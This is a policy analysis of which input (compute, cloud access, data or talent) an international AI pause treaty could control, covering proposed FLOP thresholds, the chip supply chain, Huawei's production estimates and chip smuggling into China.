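# Compute, cloud access, data or talent: which chokepoint would matter most for an international AI pause

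## What would a pause have to control, and what makes an input a chokepoint?

An international AI pause is a treaty under which states stop or cap the training of AI systems above an agreed level. None exists today. Researchers have drafted several since 2023, mostly out of concern that companies will build systems too capable for people to control, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Under any of them, a government that promises to stop large training runs would have to convince its rivals that it has stopped, and the governments that keep the promise would need a way to restrain those that never made it. Both tasks require control over something AI developers cannot do without.

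An input to AI development is a chokepoint if so few actors supply it that they can withhold or monitor it. The usual candidates are computing hardware, computing power rented over the internet, training data, and the people who know how to build AI systems.

### What goes into an AI system

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run an automated training process that feeds the network large amounts of text, images or other material and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network performs well on its task. Anyone who has the weights can then run or copy the model.

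Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify three technical inputs to AI development, all of which depend on people. Data is what the network learns from. Much of it comes from the internet and some from workers paid to label examples, and developers invest heavily in ways to generate more with less human effort. Algorithms are the design of the network and the training procedure, written as source code. Compute is the computing power that runs the algorithms on the data, together with the hardware that supplies it. The inventors of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, worked in 2017 with about as much data and compute as others already had, which illustrates what people can add by themselves.

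Algorithms are awkward to control directly. They exist in published papers, in code and in researchers' heads, so a government that wants to restrict them ends up regulating researchers.

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Training on that scale needs AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres. Analysts commonly express the capacity of these chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

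A developer can buy AI chips or rent time on someone else's, and rented chips are much easier for governments to control. When chips are sold, the seller's influence ends at delivery unless the hardware has some kind of lock, and a government that regrets the sale has to find the chips. A cloud customer sends code and data over a network to chips that stay in the provider's building. The provider knows who is paying and how much capacity they use, and it can end the service the same day.

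Cloud customers, however, can be in any country, so a ban on exporting chips does not stop a foreign firm from renting them remotely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists renting in another jurisdiction as a workaround for any scheme that depends on locating chips or tracing shipments. Scher and colleagues accept part of this gap. Under their draft, states outside the agreement could keep renting chips in member states while inspectors monitor the use, and they hold a ban on such rentals in reserve.

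### Six tests for a chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms.

Compute is *detectable* because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of power, whereas a copied dataset can be stored on hard disks that fit in a drawer.

Compute is also *excludable*, which means that a supplier can keep it from someone. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use takes nothing from anyone else's. Copying them costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall a copy that has got out. The United States has already tested the excludability of compute with export controls, laws that require a government licence to supply AI chips to certain buyers.

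Compute is *quantifiable*. States can count chips and operations, report the count and check one another's reports. Arms control has long depended on such numbers because they leave less room for disputes over wording. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. FLOP are a less settled unit than kilotons, but research ideas have no comparable unit. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, says the rules for counting FLOP still need precise definitions.

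Finally, compute comes from a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

All four properties concern how easily a government can gain control of an input. Comparing chokepoints requires two more tests: what a developer does after losing access, and how many years the control lasts.

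The fifth test is how easily a developer can find a *substitute*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts necessity first in its case for compute, and notes that the amount used to train frontier AI has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. But inputs can partly replace one another, so some are more necessary than others. Better data and algorithms can produce a more capable model from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips, because if only one were limited, capability would keep rising through the other. A substitute can also be a second source of the same input, such as a domestic chip industry instead of imports, or renting chips instead of buying them.

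*Duration* is the sixth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit models as capable as those that take 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. How much this matters depends on how long the pause has to last. Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path*, seek an answer that holds for at least 20 years, and Scher and colleagues speak of decades. A control that works for three years would help a good deal with a short pause but very little with one lasting decades.

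An input can fail one of these tests and still be of some use. For example, nobody can withhold training data that is already public, but inspectors could still monitor it, which is the other half of the definition. Scher and colleagues would make developers show inspectors all the data and code for any sizeable training run.

### What the draft agreements would limit

Ideally a pause agreement would forbid dangerous abilities directly. MIRI objects that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for. Nearly every draft agreement therefore uses a compute threshold, and forbids or monitors activities that exceed it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025),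 a review of proposals made since 2023, also proposes a treaty of this type. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

An early version, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed stopping all training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules.

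The draft by Scher and colleagues, from November 2025, keeps the upper figure and is by far the most detailed. It has the form of a treaty text, with the United States and China as the first members of a governing council. Its main limits are these:

- Parties ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- They also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with weights that anyone can download, so the authors aim to freeze those models and do not try to recall them.
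- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s has to stand in a declared facility under monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if a link faster than 25 gigabits per second joins them, or if they work together on one job.

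Aguirre proposes much higher limits. He would set a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and cap the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would report their use above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares thresholds across eight proposals. It lists the same two totals for *A Narrow Path*, with a ban at 10^27 FLOP and licences from 10^25, but speed limits lower than Aguirre's.

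Their comparison also credits Al Ramiah and colleagues with a strict ban at 10^25 FLOP, but the paper mentions that figure only as an example of the initial ceilings that regulatory proposals often cite, where crossing it brings closer scrutiny. Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave the actual limit to an expert panel that meets regularly to revise it.

The proposed caps differ so widely because they have different aims. Aguirre's is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence while leaving room for further growth. It was above every AI system in existence when he published it in March 2025, and he grants that some powerful and dangerous systems might still fit under it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI set the threshold for their ban far below the leading models of the day and a little below models just behind them, such as DeepSeek-V3. They compare the ban to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922,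 whose tonnage limits obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of ships they already had. They reason that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so it is sensible to stay under what has so far proved safe. They still call it a "gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

The lower figure is better supported than the higher one as a precaution, because people can predict so little about AI. But it is also much harder to enforce, and a short calculation shows roughly how much harder.

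### How long a forbidden training run takes

A FLOP threshold tells an inspector little until it becomes a number of chips and a number of days. The conversion is simple:

days = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Speed is the number of operations one chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips deliver in practice. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The last figure is the number of seconds in a day.

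If each H100's speed is rounded up to 10^15 FLOP per second and utilisation is 40%, 1,000 H100s perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day. They reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

The limit of 16 H100s comes from the same arithmetic. Scher and colleagues calculate that an undeclared cluster of that size would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the level at which training is banned. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. On the slower assumptions of the example above, the same 16 chips would need about five years. The rule's safety margin therefore depends a good deal on how well a violator uses the hardware, and it shrinks further as methods improve. MIRI admits that the world probably could not reliably monitor clusters this small. It hopes that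 a two-year training run, which would be unprecedented, might be discovered before it finished.

Turned around, the formula gives the number of H100s that would reach each ban in 100 days, again at 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Oversight from (FLOP) | H100s that reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 10^21 | about 290 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 290 |
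| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example only | no figure of their own | about 2,900 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 290,000 |

Buying 290 H100s would cost about $9 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues quote, roughly $500,000 for 16 chips. The chips would draw about 0.3 megawatts, scaling down from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000. The 290,000 chips in the bottom rows would cost about $9 billion and draw as much power as a small city.

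How well compute meets the first of the six tests, detectability, depends on where negotiators set the threshold. Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable, and at the scale of the bottom rows it plainly is. The claim is much weaker at 290 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden hardware is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold comes down.

### Who might break the pause

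Which chokepoint matters most also depends on whom the agreement is trying to stop. Scher and colleagues worry most about countries outside the agreement and countries inside it that run a secret project. They also consider private citizens who assemble a cluster from loose chips. These three targets call for different controls.

A party, meaning a state that has joined, may cheat. It already owns chips, employs engineers and perhaps runs chip factories, and its government can help it hide violations. Export controls do little to stop this, because the draft by Scher and colleagues presumes approval for chip transfers between parties. The constraint on a cheating party is monitoring, through declared facilities, on-site inspectors and counts that rivals can check. It is unclear how far the great powers could trust such checks. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, don't address how the United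 States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

A party may also break the rules openly, by building up capacity and then withdrawing. Scher and colleagues guard against this by treating chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, because AI chips typically last a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. They would allow equipment transfers, even between parties, only if the whole governing council agreed.

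A state that has not joined a pause agreement owes inspectors no access, so the members' main peaceful levers are withholding what it needs and applying ordinary pressure such as sanctions. Belfield (2024) proposes withholding chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states without a certified system of AI regulation from importing advanced chips. This works only while an excluded state cannot make good chips itself or rent them abroad.

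Countries outside the agreement matter even if they start behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer might reach their level in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025, but they suggest limits to what a two-country deal could achieve by itself.

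The third target is a private group, such as a company or a circle of individuals, acting without a government's backing. If it operates in a party's territory, ordinary law applies. Police can search its premises, chip sellers can report large purchases, and cloud providers can run know-your-customer checks to establish who a client is and who owns it. Such a group usually has less money than a state and fewer ways to hide. The size of the threshold matters most for this target, because a fair number of private groups could afford 290 chips but few could hide 290,000.

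The same control can therefore work well against one of these targets and badly against another. Cutting off cloud access hurts private groups and non-party companies that rent their compute, but it doesn't affect a cheating party that has its own data centres. Inspecting training data works only where inspectors are allowed in, which in practice means in the parties' own territory. Scher and colleagues ask parties to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone is gathering chips into a cluster, but don't require every chip on sale to be registered. They rely on whistleblowers to catch some of what those efforts miss.

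## Could anyone make AI chips outside the agreement?

No country currently makes leading AI chips alone. Production involves companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and at most steps one to three firms do nearly all of the work. China is trying to build the whole supply chain at home, so its progress is the best available test of whether a country outside the agreement could make these chips on its own.

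### From design to server

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, dominate AI chip design. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 they used more than 90% of the world's supply of two scarce components, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. All four pay other companies to manufacture their chips.

The manufacturer prints the design on a silicon disc, called a wafer, by lithography, which uses light to transfer a pattern from a mask. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and they cost around $250 million each, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). An older method, immersion lithography, uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a layer of very pure water that sharpens the focus. ASML also had 98.7% of the market for immersion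 machines in 2024, and Nikon of Japan had the rest, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Epoch AI counts the 3 to 5 nm nodes as advanced. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means denser circuits. Each finished wafer yields many dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

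A fast processor is of little use if it spends its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three firms make nearly all HBM. According to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), SK Hynix had 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%.

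Advanced packaging then connects the memory to the processor. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds the dense wiring between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. Epoch AI describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under TSMC's control.

Finally, contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Many more companies can do this work, so treaty members could do little to keep it from countries outside the agreement.

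| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Governments that could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | over 90% of HBM and CoWoS use, 2025 | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | 98.7% and 1.3%, 2024 | Netherlands, Japan |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | about 90% | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, mid-2026 | South Korea, United States |
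| Advanced packaging | TSMC | nearly all CoWoS | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | many contract manufacturers | less concentrated | several |

The United States also has influence over chipmaking abroad. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that US export controls bar Chinese firms from using foreign factories, such as TSMC's, to make advanced AI chips.

The scarcest component changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, which eased as TSMC expanded, followed by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. A non-party trying to buy memory quietly would have to compete with Nvidia for it.

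### Why lithography is the hardest step to replace

HBM limits Chinese production today, but EUV lithography would take a newcomer the longest to reproduce. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that it spent nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to create a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, and focuses the plasma's light with mirrors that take months to make.

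Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on a network of 5,100 suppliers. Some of these suppliers may sell EUV parts only to ASML. The German optics firm Zeiss, for instance, does its EUV work in a subsidiary that serves only ASML and is 24.9% owned by it. Anyone who wants to copy the machine therefore also has to replicate much of the industry that supplies its parts.

A lithography firm also needs customers willing to run its unfinished machines on real wafers to find their faults. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to keep EUV development going. Canon and Nikon, both experienced makers of lithography machines, never brought an EUV machine to market. Chinese chipmakers have so far shown little interest in inferior domestic machines when they could use ASML's.

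The other steps look easier. Three companies have mastered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a Chinese company is already sending samples to customers. Chinese packaging firms have decades of experience. China's Huawei can already design AI chips that people want to buy.

### What Huawei can produce

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. In a study updated in September 2026, Epoch AI uses Huawei as a proxy for all Chinese AI chip production. Epoch AI first estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, then calculates how many chips that memory supports after manufacturing losses. It converts those chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their theoretical maximum speed with the H100's.

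For 2026 its median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips:

- 750,000 are of a model, the 950PR, that makes do with slower and cheaper memory in place of HBM.
- 430,000 are older 910Cs, which use up a stockpile of Samsung HBM and memory smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026.

Together these equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. The least certain figures are those for smuggling, which Epoch AI infers from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls highly speculative. But the 80,000 chips in the last line make up only about a twentieth of the total.

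In a second calculation, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The estimate relies on forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that a smaller firm, XMC, adds a tenth as much. On these assumptions, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

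The gap has two parts, and they multiply. One is how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and the other is how much more computing speed Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

On this forecast, China's memory shortage eases a great deal in two years. Huawei gains much less than that suggests, because Nvidia's chips improve faster than its own. A treaty that relied on withholding high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would constrain China strongly in 2026 but much less by 2028.

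### Why memory holds China back

CXMT can make HBM3E, the type of memory used in many current AI chips, but not well. According to Popa, citing a Reuters report from October 2026, 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips are usable, compared with around 70% of SK Hynix's. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation.

Reports differ on how far CXMT's production has progressed. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* cited an August report that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand in 2027. According to the October report, limited production would start within two months. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and according to The Investor, both Korean firms had moved on to the next generation by 2026.

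Huawei has so far relied on a stockpile of HBM. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that one-month gap. They count 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

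Patel and colleagues also tested whether processors could be the limit. They estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that Huawei needed at most 20,000 of them to make millions of Ascend dies. They calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but at most about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. The Chinese government also seems to have concluded that HBM is the tighter limit. In the 2025 trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

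Patel and colleagues' forecast was wrong, however. They wrote in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory, and that chip makes up half of Epoch AI's count for 2026. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, and Huawei aims it at processing users' prompts, a stage of running a model that needs relatively little memory traffic. Still, the 950PR shows that a shortage of one component does not cap the number of chips for long.

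It is also unclear where some of Huawei's HBM comes from. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, but that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source.

### Making processors without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its most advanced chips with DUV machines from ASML. To get finer patterns than DUV light would normally allow, it uses multipatterning, which prints a single layer in several passes but slows production and raises costs. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. ASML can still sell China some models, but a bill before the US Congress would stop those sales.

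SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

Huawei can partly make up for low density by using more silicon, but larger dies fail more often. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with die area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre dies, a size typical of phone chips, work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would at the same defect rate. The same formula gives about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950 series, which is probably why Huawei made the 950 dies smaller.

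Analysts disagree about how well this works. According to TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, SMIC's newest process can make phone chips but isn't viable for AI chips because too few of the large dies would work. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910-series dies and TSMC made the rest. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make most of the 950 series, but says its forecasts are upper limits if processors or packaging run short before memory does.

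Even past production is uncertain. The US Department of Commerce said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is 800,000. Outside estimates differ at least fourfold, so a pause agreement cannot rely on them.

### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported this in July 2026, and TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a plan to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The comparable figure for ASML is 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

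China's EUV effort is further from production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but by then had not made a working chip. Its builders salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others secondhand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. They have struggled most to match Zeiss's optics. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

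In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, demonstrated an EUV light source that produces over 15 watts and uses 90% domestic components. The Tom's Hardware article *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs another three to five years to commercialise the technology, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

Making a working chip is still a long way from producing chips at scale. The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to forecast when Chinese EUV machines will support large-scale commercial production at 5 nm. The global industry took 23 years to get from its first commercial EUV programme in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020. The forecast dates the start of China's effort to either 2015 or 2021, and adding 23 years gives 2038 to 2044. A second method compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration tools of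 2006 to 2008, which it resembles. Those tools were 12 to 14 years from the same milestone, which gives 2037 to 2039. For DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips at scale, the two methods give dates around 2035.

Other forecasters expect faster progress. The bank UBS, whose analysis TrendForce summarises, thinks China could produce immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years, though it considers EUV unlikely within a decade. Dylan Patel, who was lead author on the study of Huawei's production, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different milestones. UBS is forecasting when machines will leave the factory, while the AI Futures Project is forecasting when they will make 7 nm chips reliably. The "pre-commercial" stage can also last many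 years, since the term could have described ASML's own EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

ASML's timetable may still be a poor guide to China's. China knows which technical approaches succeeded, has hired people who worked on them and has stolen some of ASML's secrets. It can also use AI for software, simulation and perhaps the research itself, which ASML could not do in the 2010s. The AI Futures Project lists this as a large source of uncertainty. But CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* warns that Chinese state funding often leads to duplicated projects and money trapped in ventures that cannot work. The late 2030s are a reasonable central guess for Chinese EUV, though an earlier date is more likely than ASML's history suggests.

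### More optimistic forecasts, and why 1% is still a lot

McGuire, who argues for keeping export controls, tested whether a generous assumption about Huawei would change the result. He doubled the high-end public estimates, to 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Epoch AI also tested two generous cases. In one, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese firms can supply it, which would cost over $40 billion. In the other, Chinese memory capacity grows faster than analysts expect up to 2030.

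| Year | Assumption | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026 | McGuire, 2 million chips | not given | 4% |
| 2027 | McGuire, 4 million chips | not given | 2% |
| 2028 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028 | Epoch AI, tenfold smuggling of HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
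| 2030 | Epoch AI, rapid growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Huawei stays far behind in every row. After 2030 it is relying on stacking processor dies, which would raise density without EUV, but Nvidia plans to stack denser dies about two years earlier.

These comparisons with Nvidia are useful for judging a race between the United States and China. A pause agreement sets an absolute limit, and Huawei's output is very large compared with that limit. About 290 H100s can reach the strictest cap, 10^24 FLOP, in 100 days. A 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so Huawei would need fewer than 600 of them. On average, Huawei makes more than that each day, even counting only the chips that use Chinese HBM alone.

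The 240,000 950DT chips with Chinese HBM have about as much computing power as 120,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could reach even the loosest cap, 10^27 FLOP, in roughly eight months. Huawei's whole output for 2026 could reach it in about a month.

In practice it would take longer. Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does, and when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. Huawei also sells to many customers, most of whom want to run models rather than train them. A government determined to break a pause could still collect enough chips in one place and accept the inefficiency.

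Withholding chips and machines can therefore keep China well behind the frontier, but keeping it under a compute cap would require China to join the agreement. States with no chip industry are much easier to cut off from AI chips, as long as China does not supply them, and for now China cannot make enough to meet its own demand.

### How Huawei bought 2.9 million dies from TSMC

The supply chain's concentration did not stop Huawei from using TSMC, the most important company in the chain. TSMC cut Huawei off in September 2020 under American rules, but Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei later received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. McGuire dates their manufacture to 2023 and 2024.

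TSMC makes whatever design a customer submits, so it has to know who the customer is and whom the chips are for. Huawei ordered through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company, and bought roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers this way in 2024 alone. When analysts took apart a Huawei 910C, they found a TSMC processor and Korean memory.

Each 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for up to 1.45 million chips. They supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still learning to make its own dies. The concentration of chipmaking made the damage worse in one respect, because TSMC is so large and so good that deceiving it alone was enough to supply Huawei for both years.

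There were other lapses too. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. They also describe how two distributors got around the controls on memory by sending HBM to China attached to chips that did not work.

### Counting chips at the factory

Export controls depend on the supplier knowing who its customer is. A pause agreement could remove that weakness by having inspectors count every AI chip at the factory, whoever ordered it. Inspectors would then have counted Sophgo's dies as AI processors. They could identify most such dies by size, since each die in a 910C has nearly five times the area of the phone chip in Epoch AI's example.

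Packaging plants are the best place to count AI chips. AI takes only about 11% of the most advanced wafers, so inspectors at a TSMC wafer factory would have to separate AI processors from the far more numerous phone and PC chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and TSMC's CoWoS packaging go almost entirely into AI chips. Inspectors could also check the memory and packaging counts against each other. An Nvidia Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of HBM, so if the memory makers ship 8 million stacks for it, close to a million chips should come out of the packaging plants. A large shortfall would mean that someone had diverted memory or hidden chips. Under such a system, 7 million stacks could not have gone to China in a month without other governments noticing at once.

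Inspectors in China would have to count processor dies as well as HBM, both at SMIC and at the factories Huawei is building for itself. Counting only HBM would miss the 950PR, which has none. This year's 950PRs are equivalent to about 380,000 H100s, more than enough to reach even the loosest cap in 100 days.

Export controls let factories keep making chips for permitted buyers, so there are always new chips to divert. An agreement could end that supply by halting production. Halting high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would disrupt the rest of the electronics industry fairly little, whereas halting advanced wafers would disrupt the supply of phones and computers. Halting packaging would also take effect sooner. TSMC packages a chip about 8 weeks before shipment but makes the processor about 16 weeks before, so if only wafer production stopped, chips would keep shipping for nearly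 four months.

Suppliers and buyers could also stockpile dies and memory before the halt began. Samsung's rush of December 2024 shows how they respond to a month's notice, and treaty negotiations would give them far longer. The parties would need to start counting during the negotiations and include these stockpiles in the first declaration.

The hardest violation to rule out is a secret factory. It would need lithography machines, and nearly all of China's immersion machines now come from ASML, which knows how many it sold. Inspectors could ask to see each one. As Chinese production grows beyond the 20 machines planned for 2027, inspectors would also have to count machines at the plants that make them.

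## How many chips get past today's export controls?

Governments that want to keep AI chips from a country currently rely on export controls, with no inspectors counting chips at the factory. The biggest test of these controls is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The United States began to require licences for sales of these chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly slower chips that complied with them. Smugglers have kept bringing chips into China, and the number they bring in is the best available evidence of how well governments can withhold chips.

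Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough study, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at that time, roughly what the American developer xAI had, and about a third of all the compute in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

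### Counting from both ends

A smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain outside China and then resold to a buyer inside China. Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips separately from each step, diversion and resale, and the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI lists the chip diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list has twelve entries, from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro with about 80,000. Together they come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and one involving a Singaporean company called Megaspeed (111,000) make up almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalent total.

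Epoch AI then lowers this total, because some allegations are false or exaggerated and some diverted chips never reach China. It assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China. For Megaspeed, its range runs from none to all of the 50,000 chips in question. It also subtracts roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle value for each adjustment reduces the total from 282,000 to about 150,000.

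The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that ever comes to light. Epoch AI's median for this is about 25%:

150,000 / 0.25 = 600,000

Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, instead of using middle values. This gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

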